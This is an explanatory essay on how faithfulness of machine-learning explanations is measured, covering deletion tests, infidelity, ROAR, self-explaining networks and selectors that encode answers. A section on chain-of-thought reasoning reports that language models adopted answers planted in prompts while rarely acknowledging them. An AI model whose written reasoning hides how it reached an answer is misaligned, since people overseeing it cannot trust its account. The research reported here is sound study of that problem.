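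The same word can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a film review contains two equally negative words, "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and a classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.93 with "dreadful" alone and 0.94 with only "dreadful" deleted. The sufficiency score is therefore 0.02, which is very good, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.01, which is very poor. Both scores are correct, because "dreadful" is enough to produce the prediction, but "unwatchable" still produces it when "dreadful" is deleted. If the explanation contains both words and deleting them lowers the probability to 0.40, comprehensiveness rises to 0.55.

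Many methods score every word instead of selecting some. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scored 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops. They also compute the result for random scores, since the typical drop depends on the model. On film reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. Attention weights had 0.129 and 0.097, and LIME had 0.187 and 0.093. All of these explanations were for the same classifier, which had an F1 score (a measure related to accuracy) of 0.970. Attention weights matched the annotators' passages best, though LIME did better on both faithfulness measures.

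### Predicting the size of the drop

Feature scores can also be read as quantities. If a method gives one word a score of 0.3 and another 0.1, perhaps deleting both should lower the output by about 0.4. One measure, which Shanklin and colleagues list as faithfulness correlation, tests a loose version of this. It deletes many random sets *S* of features, all of the same size, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the deleted features' scores *φ<sub>j</sub>*:

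$$\mathrm{Corr}_S\Big(s(x)-s(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)$$

A correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every score by ten makes no difference. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace a correlation of this kind with a squared error, which does depend on scale, and allow any change *I* to the input in place of deletions:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb E_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

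This quantity is called infidelity, and lower values are better. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when deleted, *I*<sup>⊤</sup>*φ* is the sum of the deleted words' scores, and the formula compares that sum with the actual drop in the model's output.

In the film review, deleting either damning word alone lowers the model's output by 0.01, and deleting both lowers it by 0.55. If the test deletes only one word at a time, the ideal scores are 0.01 each, which makes both words look irrelevant. If it always deletes both, scores of 0.275 each are perfect. If it does all three deletions equally often, the best possible scores are about 0.19 each, and they still miss each drop by about 0.18 because the effects of the two words are not additive.

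The choice of *I* therefore strongly affects which explanation has the lowest infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues prove in general. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient of the output. For setting single features to zero, it is occlusion, and for a certain random choice of feature sets, it is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. Yeh and colleagues rightly present this as a unification of existing methods, but it also means that the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best. Some choices are easier to defend than others. For images, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove whole squares, because the pixels around a single missing pixel contain almost all the same information.

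### Inputs unlike the training data

All the deletion tests have the problem that their inputs are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the network was trained on. Examples are a photograph with half its pixels greyed out and a review cut down to the word "dreadful". The network's outputs for such inputs are extrapolations, so the 0.93 for "dreadful" alone could partly reflect how the classifier happens to treat one-word texts.

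Hooker and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on the degraded photographs reached 63.53%. The degraded photographs evidently still contained most of what a network needs to recognise the object, and the first network's accuracy fell mostly because they were unlike the photographs it was trained on.

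Masking can also bias predictions towards a particular class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes medical images in which masking unimportant regions pushed the prediction towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. A deletion test would count those regions as evidence for the tumour.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the concern about out-of-distribution inputs but find the usual argument for it too weak. The argument is that one cannot tell whether a drop comes from lost information or from an odd input. They reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the features changed the output, and that a model trained on such odd inputs would be a different model.

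Their own argument starts from the expectation that such explanations reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose somebody trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then "deletes" a word by replacing it with a special mask marker. Every deleted input becomes the same lone marker, which never occurred in the training data for this task. The model's output for that marker depends on the random starting weights and training settings, and every explanation and score computed this way uses that output. I find this version more convincing because it shows what is wrong with the result even when the arithmetic is beyond dispute.

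Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on reduced inputs too. During training, they add a copy of each text with most of its words removed at random, under the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on reduced texts. It also changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by one search procedure fell from 55.8 to 31.6 (in percentage points of probability). On a dataset of sentence pairs, a gradient-based search lost its 26-point lead on sufficiency over integrated gradients, a popular post-hoc method. Some of this may be a real change in what the models rely on, since retraining produces a different model. But they also found that the scores of models trained only on full texts are easier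 to push to extremes, because some odd subset of words will usually move the probability close to 0 or 1. Trying random subsets and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

A related proposal is to leave the model unchanged and score explanations with a separate evaluator trained on random subsets of the features. Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator's scores may not reflect the original model.

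### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It takes four steps:

1. Compute feature scores for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored pixels (say 30% of them) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

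A larger fall in accuracy indicates better feature scores. The new network was trained on images with greyed-out pixels, so a fall in accuracy should result from the loss of useful information rather than from the pixels being unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of post-hoc methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than deleting pixels at random, although all three had seemed to work when the networks were not retrained. The only methods that clearly beat random deletion combine many noisy estimates, either by averaging their squares or by taking their variance.

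ROAR tests a somewhat different claim from the deletion measures, because the retrained network is not the one that the explanation describes. If "dreadful" were deleted from every review in a dataset where "unwatchable" always appears beside it, a new network would learn from "unwatchable" and lose no accuracy, even if the original network had relied entirely on "dreadful". Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend removing several different fractions of the inputs, so that a sudden fall in accuracy shows when the last copy of the information has gone. They also give a warning that matters for select-then-predict networks. If a model explicitly ignores some inputs, the experimenter must mask those inputs before retraining, or the new network may start to use them.

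Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic fault in ROAR by comparing two ways of deleting half of a bird photograph. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Since neither method used any information about a model, ROAR evidently rewards compact shapes.

An example in the paper shows why the score can mislead. The input is two coin flips, and the label equals the first. An informative explanation points to whichever coin the model relies on, which for some models is the second. An explanation that always points to the first coin reveals nothing about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing that coin always removes the information needed to predict the label. ROAR measures how much information the deleted features carried about the *label*,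 but the model may have relied on other features.

Song and colleagues then checked whether this happens with real explanations by blurring the maps of feature scores. Blurring cannot add information about the network that produced the map, yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing filter did so in 74. This also casts some doubt on the original ranking. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two kinds of method that did well tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of that success may be due to the shape of the deleted area.

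Researchers have proposed several successors. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAD addresses the problem that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class, and it fills in the missing parts instead of retraining. F-Fidelity and GOAR, according to the same paper, try to make the tests more robust to unfamiliar inputs. ROAD still tends to give smooth maps better scores, and blurring improved its scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

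Another option is to use no altered inputs at all. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare real inputs with each other. Their example is a classifier that labels a landscape "savannah" and explains that the picture contains a zebra. Consistency is the chance that another picture with the same explanation gets the same class. Sufficiency, in their sense, is the chance that another picture with a zebra in it gets the same class, whatever explanation it receives:

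$$m^c(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\big)$$

$$m^s(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ is true of }x'\big)$$

Here *x′* is drawn from the data the system will meet in use, so faithfulness depends on where people use the system. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal classifier can ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. The method works only if each explanation applies to many inputs. Consistency equals the accuracy with which one can guess the predicted class from the explanation, so an explanation that merely restated the class would be perfectly consistent without explaining the prediction.

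### Measures that disagree

These measures test different claims, so better deletion procedures would not make them agree. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four features, each present or absent. The model outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The researchers compare three sets of feature scores, labelled A, B and C here. Infidelity uses all four scores in a set and removes one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two top-scored features.

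| Explanation | Scores for features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each measure. A gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero. But most of feature 1's effect comes from its combination with features 3 and 4, and without them features 1 and 2 score only 1 out of 20, so A has the worst sufficiency of the three. For the same reason, deleting features 3 and 4 lowers the score by 19, which gives C the best comprehensiveness.

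Shanklin and colleagues invented this model to prove that such reversals are possible, but the proof does not show how common they are. There is evidence that faithfulness measures often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method that scored best on one measure often scored worst on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

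For Shanklin and colleagues, that still leaves open which result to act on. They break a measure down into three choices:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

The comparisons *ω*, drawn from a distribution *ν*, are the altered inputs to try. The assessment *ℓ* defines which model responses count as favourable, such as a large drop, a small drop or a drop of the predicted size. The aggregation 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Eight existing measures fit this form, including sufficiency, comprehensiveness, infidelity and faithfulness correlation. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model as well as the input.

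Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures are exact readings of different quantities, not noisy readings of a single one, so averaging them or looking for the most precise would not resolve their disagreement. Highlighting a word could mean that the word is enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on it, and in the film review only one of those is true. A faithful explanation has to be accurate about the model, but which claim has to be accurate depends on how people use the explanation.

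One test case is the notice of reasons that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the applicant's characteristics. Suppose that a short credit history and high credit usage together add 4 points of risk but neither adds anything alone, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to credit history and usage, so a notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the usage figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed item. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

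This doesn't mean that lenders should rank reasons by the effect of changing each one alone. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so this ranking would credit neither. The same is true of the two damning words. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports some choices, such as a reference profile close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to treat combined effects. Their demand for a justification is reasonable, but it won't always narrow the choice to one measure.

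The choice of faithfulness measure can affect how a system behaves as well as how methods are ranked. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that withholds a prediction when its explanation seems poor. The system bases that decision partly on measured faithfulness, so a different measure could change which predictions it withholds.

All eight measures in Shanklin and colleagues' scheme judge an explanation by the model's outputs. They also mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. DeYoung and colleagues relied on something like this view for select-then-predict networks. They considered the selected words "inherently faithful" because the predictor receives no other input, and noted that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. For those networks, they reported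 task performance and agreement with human annotators but did not compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

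## The argument that accuracy is enough

DeYoung and colleagues skipped the faithfulness measures for select-then-predict networks because of how those networks are built. Extended to all self-explaining networks, their reasoning becomes an argument for judging the networks by accuracy:

1. The variables in the explanation take part in computing the prediction.
2. The explanation therefore cannot misreport how the model reached the prediction.
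3. So it only remains to test whether this way of deciding works on new data, which accuracy measures.

Few authors state all three premises. Nauta and colleagues come closest. They hold that when the model and the explanation are the same thing, the agreement rate does not apply, and one can measure predictive performance, such as classification accuracy, instead. When the two are separate, they don't count the model's accuracy as a measure of explanation quality. Their examples of models that explain themselves are decision rules and decision trees, but their definition also covers self-explaining neural networks. They also found that some authors ran no quantitative tests of their explanations because they considered the architecture inherently interpretable.

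Other authors accept only part of the argument. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) argues that because the predictor uses only the selected words, those words must have been responsible for the classification. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) consider a prototype network's reasoning correct by design, except for the pictures that show people what the prototypes are. They still recommend many tests besides accuracy, such as whether an explanation stays stable under small changes to the image.

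### When people can read the whole model

The argument works best for models that are simple enough to read in full. Rudin, who also co-wrote the papers on ProtoPNet and the additive loan model, makes the case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the first model unnecessary, and an imperfect one is wrong for some inputs. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it provides its own explanation.

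One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts whether a person will be rearrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had similar error rates to COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula and more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Anyone who applies the three rules to a defendant gets the model's output, so nobody needs to test whether the rules describe the model. They still need to test how often the rules are right, which is what accuracy measures.

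Rudin's policy proposals use accuracy in the same way. One would forbid companies from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well, which she thinks is often the case. A weaker one would require them to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Both use accuracy to choose between models, but someone must first establish by other means that one of them is interpretable.

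Some arithmetic shows how accuracy takes over from the agreement rate. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and a stand-in agrees with it on 950. They disagree on 50 cases. If the network was right on all 50, the stand-in is wrong on them and gets 850 cases right in total. If the network was wrong on all 50, the stand-in may be right on every one, for a total of 950. The stand-in's accuracy is therefore between 85% and 95%. In general, for a network *g* and a stand-in *h*,

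$$\big|\,\text{accuracy}(h)-\text{accuracy}(g)\,\big|\;\le\;1-\text{agreement}$$

When agreement is complete, the right-hand side is zero and the two accuracies are equal. Accuracy is then the only measure of whether the model is any good. This was the case when Iwata and Yoshikawa used their stand-in as the classifier.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that one model describes another. Two models that each get 900 of 1,000 cases right can disagree on 200 if they make no mistakes in common. Even models that agree on every case may use different features. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, where age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could match most predictions of a model that never receives it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that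 COMPAS itself depended on race. A self-explaining network avoids this error because there is no second model that could use different features.

Sufficiency also becomes trivial when the predictor sees only the selection. Let *x<sub>R</sub>* be the words that the selector keeps and *p*(*x<sub>R</sub>*) the probability that the predictor computes from them. The network's output for the full text is already *s*(*x*) = *p*(*x<sub>R</sub>*), so giving the predictor the same words again changes nothing:

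$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-p(x_R)=p(x_R)-p(x_R)=0$$

A score of zero is perfect, but a selector that always kept the third word of a review would also get it. The score follows from the model's architecture and provides no information about the selected words. Running the selector again on the shortened text would make the score informative, because the selector might then choose different words. But the shortened text is unlike the reviews the selector was trained on.

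### Taking part in the computation

The first premise is true of self-explaining networks by definition, but it is a weak condition, since every hidden layer of every neural network helps compute the output. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) compares selected words with the list of numbers that an ordinary image classifier passes to its last layer. Those numbers also cause the prediction, and similar pictures even tend to have similar numbers. Yet people rarely treat them as an explanation, because the network that computes them is a black box. Zheng and colleagues argue that selected words should not be treated as an explanation either when nobody understands the selector.

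The selected words explain only the last step, the predictor's classification. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describes how these words can differ from the ones the selector based its own reasoning on. A selector may in effect settle the class using one passage and then pass on a different one that leads the predictor to the same class. For a long product review with both praise and complaints, it might pass on just the word "nice". Zheng and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the selector classifies the whole review, then keeps one word if the result is positive and two if it is negative. Because the predictor only has to count words, the network can be as accurate as a classifier that reads everything. It also has perfect sufficiency, even though the selected words don't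 explain why the review was classified as positive or negative.

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, in a text called a chain of thought, is a harder case. The model generates this text piece by piece, taking everything written so far as input for the next piece, so the reasoning does take part in computing the answer. That isn't enough to make the model self-explaining, so there is more to check than its accuracy. The text is not a bottleneck like the selected words or the named concepts, because the model still has the question as input while it writes the answer. It can also compute a good deal internally that never appears in the text.

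*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's chain of thought faithful. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must really depend on the steps, and the text must include every critical factor. The reasoning must also be valid, though the paper applies this condition less strictly because a model may actually have reasoned badly. Using the text as an input does not guarantee that any of these conditions is met.

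One of their examples is a question about the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model might wrongly calculate the third side as 16 cm, then add 13 instead, without explanation, and give the correct answer, 30 cm. Anyone who used the 16 cm it wrote down would get 33 cm. The answer still counts as correct when accuracy is measured, although the model must have obtained the 13 in some way it didn't write down.

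Barez and colleagues also review experiments in which researchers inserted an answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. In another example, a model's reasoning about the square root of 144 includes the step "144 = 12 × 12", which looks like the reason for its answer, but the model still answers 12 when the step is deleted.

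The case for trusting a model's written reasoning is stronger on difficult tasks. Some researchers argue that models cannot solve these tasks without intermediate steps, so the written reasoning is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. But an increase in accuracy does not show that the model used the reasoning it wrote. On some tasks, models also did better when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Models trained on corrupted reasoning steps have also performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation that additional text allows.

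Many researchers nevertheless rely on a model's written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning reflecting the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%).

The first premise therefore needs to be stronger. The prediction must depend on the input only through the variables that people see. A strict concept bottleneck satisfies this for its last step, but the written reasoning of a language model does not. Even the stronger premise doesn't cover how the network computed those variables.

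### Exact sums that mislead

An explanation can describe the arithmetic exactly and still mislead people about how the model behaves. Take the handwritten digit from the earlier SENN example, in which the diagonal stroke adds 1.6 to the score for "7" and the loop subtracts 0.5. A reader would probably conclude that without the stroke the score would be 1.6 lower. There are two ways to check this. One can set the stroke's weight *θ*<sub>1</sub> to zero inside the network, or one can erase the stroke from the picture, so that *h*<sub>1</sub> becomes 0. In the second case the network computes new weights for the new picture. Suppose that the loop's weight *θ*<sub>2</sub> moves from −1 to 2:

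| | Stroke: *θ*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> | Loop: *θ*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> | Score for "7" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 | |
| Weight set to zero | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Stroke erased | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Setting the weight to zero lowers the score by exactly the expected 1.6, but erasing the stroke lowers it by only 0.1. Although the explanation describes the sum correctly, it overstates the stroke's contribution by a factor of 16.

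Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test faithfulness by setting each concept's weight to zero and comparing the original weight with the resulting drop in probability. In a plain sum, removing a concept this way always lowers the score by exactly that concept's term, whatever the network has learned. Because they measured drops in probability rather than in the score, their results were not guaranteed to be perfect. The test still cannot detect the problem in the table, because it keeps all the other weights fixed.

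Their stability condition does limit the problem. If the constant *L* were 1 over this range, a change of 0.8 in *h*<sub>1</sub> could move the weights by at most 0.8. The loop's weight would then stay between −1.8 and −0.2, and erasing the stroke would lower the score by between 1.2 and 2.0, reasonably close to the expected 1.6. The jump in the table requires an *L* of at least 3.75. How well the explanation predicts the effect of erasing the stroke therefore depends on *L*, and training does not guarantee that *L* is small. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is small. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the largest penalty they tried, but without the penalty, slight changes to an image could lead to contradictory explanations.

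A defender of the second premise could reply that the explanation only records how this one score came about, and that nobody promised it would predict the score for a different picture. The record is exact, but people usually want more from an explanation. A rejected borrower who learns that past delinquencies raised the risk score will want to know what the score would be without them. The borrower can work this out from the additive loan model's points tables, which are the same for every applicant, but not from SENN's weights, which change with the input.

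Another gap between the explanation and the model appears when someone converts the network's variables into a form that people can look at. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) notes that a graph network's explanation may be faithful to its prototypes by construction but lose that guarantee once it is translated into nodes and edges. Nauta and Seifert add that prototype explanations deliberately leave out all the calculations of the underlying image network. If the explanation were the whole model, people could use it to work out the prediction, as they can with Rudin's three rules. In a study that Nauta and Seifert cite, participants saw explanations from ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They correctly guessed only 43% of its outputs when it was right and 33% when it was wrong.

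### Testing explanations against labels

If the second premise fails, accuracy won't reveal it, because accuracy is calculated without the explanation. In SENN, many different sets of weights give the same score. For the digit, the weights (0.5, 1.4) produce 0.4 for the stroke and 0.7 for the loop, which again add up to 1.1. So two networks could share the same concepts, assign the same scores to every picture and therefore have the same accuracy, even though the loop counts against a "7" in one network and in favour of it in the other.

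Whether this makes either explanation unfaithful depends on what one means by a model's reasoning. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, some existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains the two networks differently is unfaithful. Rudin's example of race suggests instead that models can give the same outputs for different reasons. If so, each explanation could be right about its own network. Under either view, accuracy would not help determine whether the explanations are faithful.

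Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep true labels out of tests of faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and labels bring in people's views of what the model ought to have done. This excludes accuracy as a measure of faithfulness. They also want self-explaining models to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Building the explanation into the model settles at most one of the tests they review, whether the explanation yields the same output as the model. It doesn't settle whether similar inputs get similar explanations, or whether deleting the parts marked as important changes the output. Attention weights are one reason for their caution, and *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) counts them among many supposedly interpretable designs that later proved unfaithful.

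Rudin disagrees with Jacovi and Goldberg less than it may seem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some inputs because it approximates the model and so loses information. Rudin believes this of post-hoc explanations but exempts models that are their own explanation. The exemption is sound for her three rules, which leave nothing out, but it becomes harder to defend as more of the model is hidden from people. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones whose form is only lightly constrained, and a model like SENN, whose weights are computed by a deep network, is far from the transparent end. For such networks, Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for tests seems right. They also propose measuring *how* faithful explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input, which would be more informative than a yes or no based on the architecture.

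Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who introduced self-explaining neural networks (SENN), first checked that their networks performed about as well as ordinary ones. They then tested whether the explanations were understandable, whether the features marked as relevant mattered, and whether similar inputs received similar explanations. Accuracy is a sensible first check, but an accurate model can still fail the other three. It comes first because, as Murdoch and colleagues point out, any later analysis of a model is suspect if the model represents the underlying problem badly.

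## Selected features that encode the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a select-then-predict network that identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy after its selector had hidden all but one of each image's 784 pixels. The remaining pixel could be a black one from the background. A single pixel can't show which of the ten digits was written. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and passed the answer to the predictor through the pixel's position. This failure is called encoding, and a network that does it can still score well on accuracy.

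### How one pixel can carry the class

The network was an instance of L2X, which its inventors had proposed as an explanation method. L2X and a similar method called INVASE train a single selector that marks the important features of any input in one pass, so they are much faster than methods that start a new search for every input. Training needs some way to score the selector's choices. Both methods use a predictor that receives only the chosen features and learns at the same time as the selector. If the predictor learns from the true labels, the pair has the same architecture as Lei and colleagues' network for beer reviews and can serve as a classifier. In outline, the two parts maximise one objective together:

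$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\Big[\log q_\theta\big(y\mid m(x,s)\big)-\lambda\|s\|_0\Big]$$

The selector, with parameters *β*, produces the selection *s*. The masked input *m*(*x*, *s*) shows the selected features and hides the rest, and *q<sub>θ</sub>* is the predictor's probability for the true class. The objective penalizes each selected feature by *λ* (L2X fixes the number of features instead). It does not require the prediction to depend on the selected features' values.

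Jethani and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many features as classes, the selector and predictor can match the accuracy of the best classifier of the full input with only one selected feature. For example, each digit can be assigned its own pixel. The selector works out the most probable digit from the whole picture and keeps the pixel assigned to it. The predictor then identifies the digit from the pixel's position, ignoring its brightness. Even with more classes than features, the selector can often encode the answer in a combination of features, since ten features allow 1,024 different selections. The penalty makes the problem worse, because selecting a second pixel would increase the penalty by *λ* without improving accuracy.

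Networks that select words have the same incentive to encode the answer, because their selector and predictor also share one training loss. The predictor can't use hidden features directly, which *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls "certification of exclusion", but the selector can still encode the answer in its choice of features. In the one-pixel network, the 783 hidden pixels determine the prediction by influencing which pixel the selector shows, and the visible pixel contributes little beyond its position.

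### Leaving out the feature that decides

Encoding can also produce selections that look sensible. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) discusses an example from Jethani and colleagues, in which a model predicts which patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, images of the heart are informative about the patient's chances. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest x-ray may be more useful. A selector could read an abnormal troponin value and keep only the heart images. The selection would still reveal the abnormal value to the predictor, because the selector would have kept the x-ray if troponin were normal. A doctor who saw the selection would not learn why the heart images mattered.

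Troponin is a control flow feature, meaning that it determines which other features matter. A second lemma by Jethani and colleagues covers labels that depend on the input through a decision tree, where control flow features choose the branch and separate features determine the label at its end. The best solution for a jointly trained pair then never selects the control flow features, because the choice of the other features already reveals the branch and selecting more would only add to the penalty.

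In a small example from Puli and colleagues, we can calculate what such a selection hides. The input is three fair coins. If the third shows heads, the label equals the first coin with probability 0.9. If it shows tails, the label equals the second coin with probability 0.9. The selector uses the third coin to identify which of the first two matters, and keeps only that one. Suppose it keeps the first coin, which shows heads. Given only that value, the probability that the label is heads is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if the first coin matters) and 0.5 (if it doesn't). But the predictor can infer from the selection that the first coin matters, so it can assign heads a probability of 0.9.

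The difference between 0.7 and 0.9 is the basis of their definition. Let *v* be the selected features and *x<sub>v</sub>* their values. A selector encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

$$p\big(y\mid x_v,\ \text{the selector chose }v\big)\neq p\big(y\mid x_v\big)$$

Under this definition, a selector encodes the answer when its choice of features gives information about the label beyond the features' values. The definition covers both the black pixel and the missing troponin value. If a selector doesn't encode the answer and its selections predict the label well, the prediction must come from the selected features' values, so people can take the selection at face value.

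### An evaluator that never learned the code

Jethani and colleagues' test for encoding, EVAL-X, gives the selections to a new predictor that has had no chance to learn the selector's code. It works as follows:

1. For every training example, flip a fair coin for each feature and hide the features that come up tails.
2. Train a new network to predict the true label from the features that remain, with fresh coin flips each time an example comes up.
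3. Take the selector under test, let it choose features for the held-out inputs, and hide everything else.
4. Give these reduced inputs to the new network and measure how often it predicts the correct class.

Because the coin flips are independent of the label, the evaluator cannot learn to predict the label from which features are hidden. If training succeeds completely, it outputs the true probability of each class given the values of any subset of features, which is the 0.7 in the coin example. One network replaces a separate model for every subset, and even eleven features have 2,048 subsets.

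Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, INVASE and two networks of their own, REAL-X and BASE-X. REAL-X trains its predictor separately, as explained below. BASE-X optimises in the same way but trains the two parts jointly, so comparing the two networks isolates the effect of joint training. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and distinguishing chest x-rays with an enlarged heart from normal ones.

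| Network | Digits: accuracy | Digits: EVAL-X accuracy | X-rays: accuracy | X-rays: EVAL-X accuracy | Radiologists' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 97.8% | – | 78.0% | – | – |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |

On the digits, L2X had the highest accuracy of the four selecting networks but by far the lowest EVAL-X accuracy. Its 11.4% is about what always answering "1", the most common digit, would score. BASE-X also encoded some digits, marking a 1 or a 7 with a few pixels or none. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, and REAL-X selected the digit's strokes or the regions that distinguish it from other digits.

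The x-ray accuracies are practically identical, since the gap between 75.0% and 74.3% is only two patients with 300 test images. About half of the x-rays showed an enlarged heart, so EVAL-X accuracies of 52% to 54% are close to guessing, and REAL-X's 70.3% is clearly better.

The way Jethani and colleagues chose the settings partly explains the size of these gaps. For each method, they used the version that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within five points of the full model's. This rule favours selections that encode the answer in few features. L2X could have kept up to 200 pixels, and its selections might have been more informative if it had kept more. But a developer who trusted accuracy would probably choose the same way, since a shorter explanation with little loss of accuracy would seem better.

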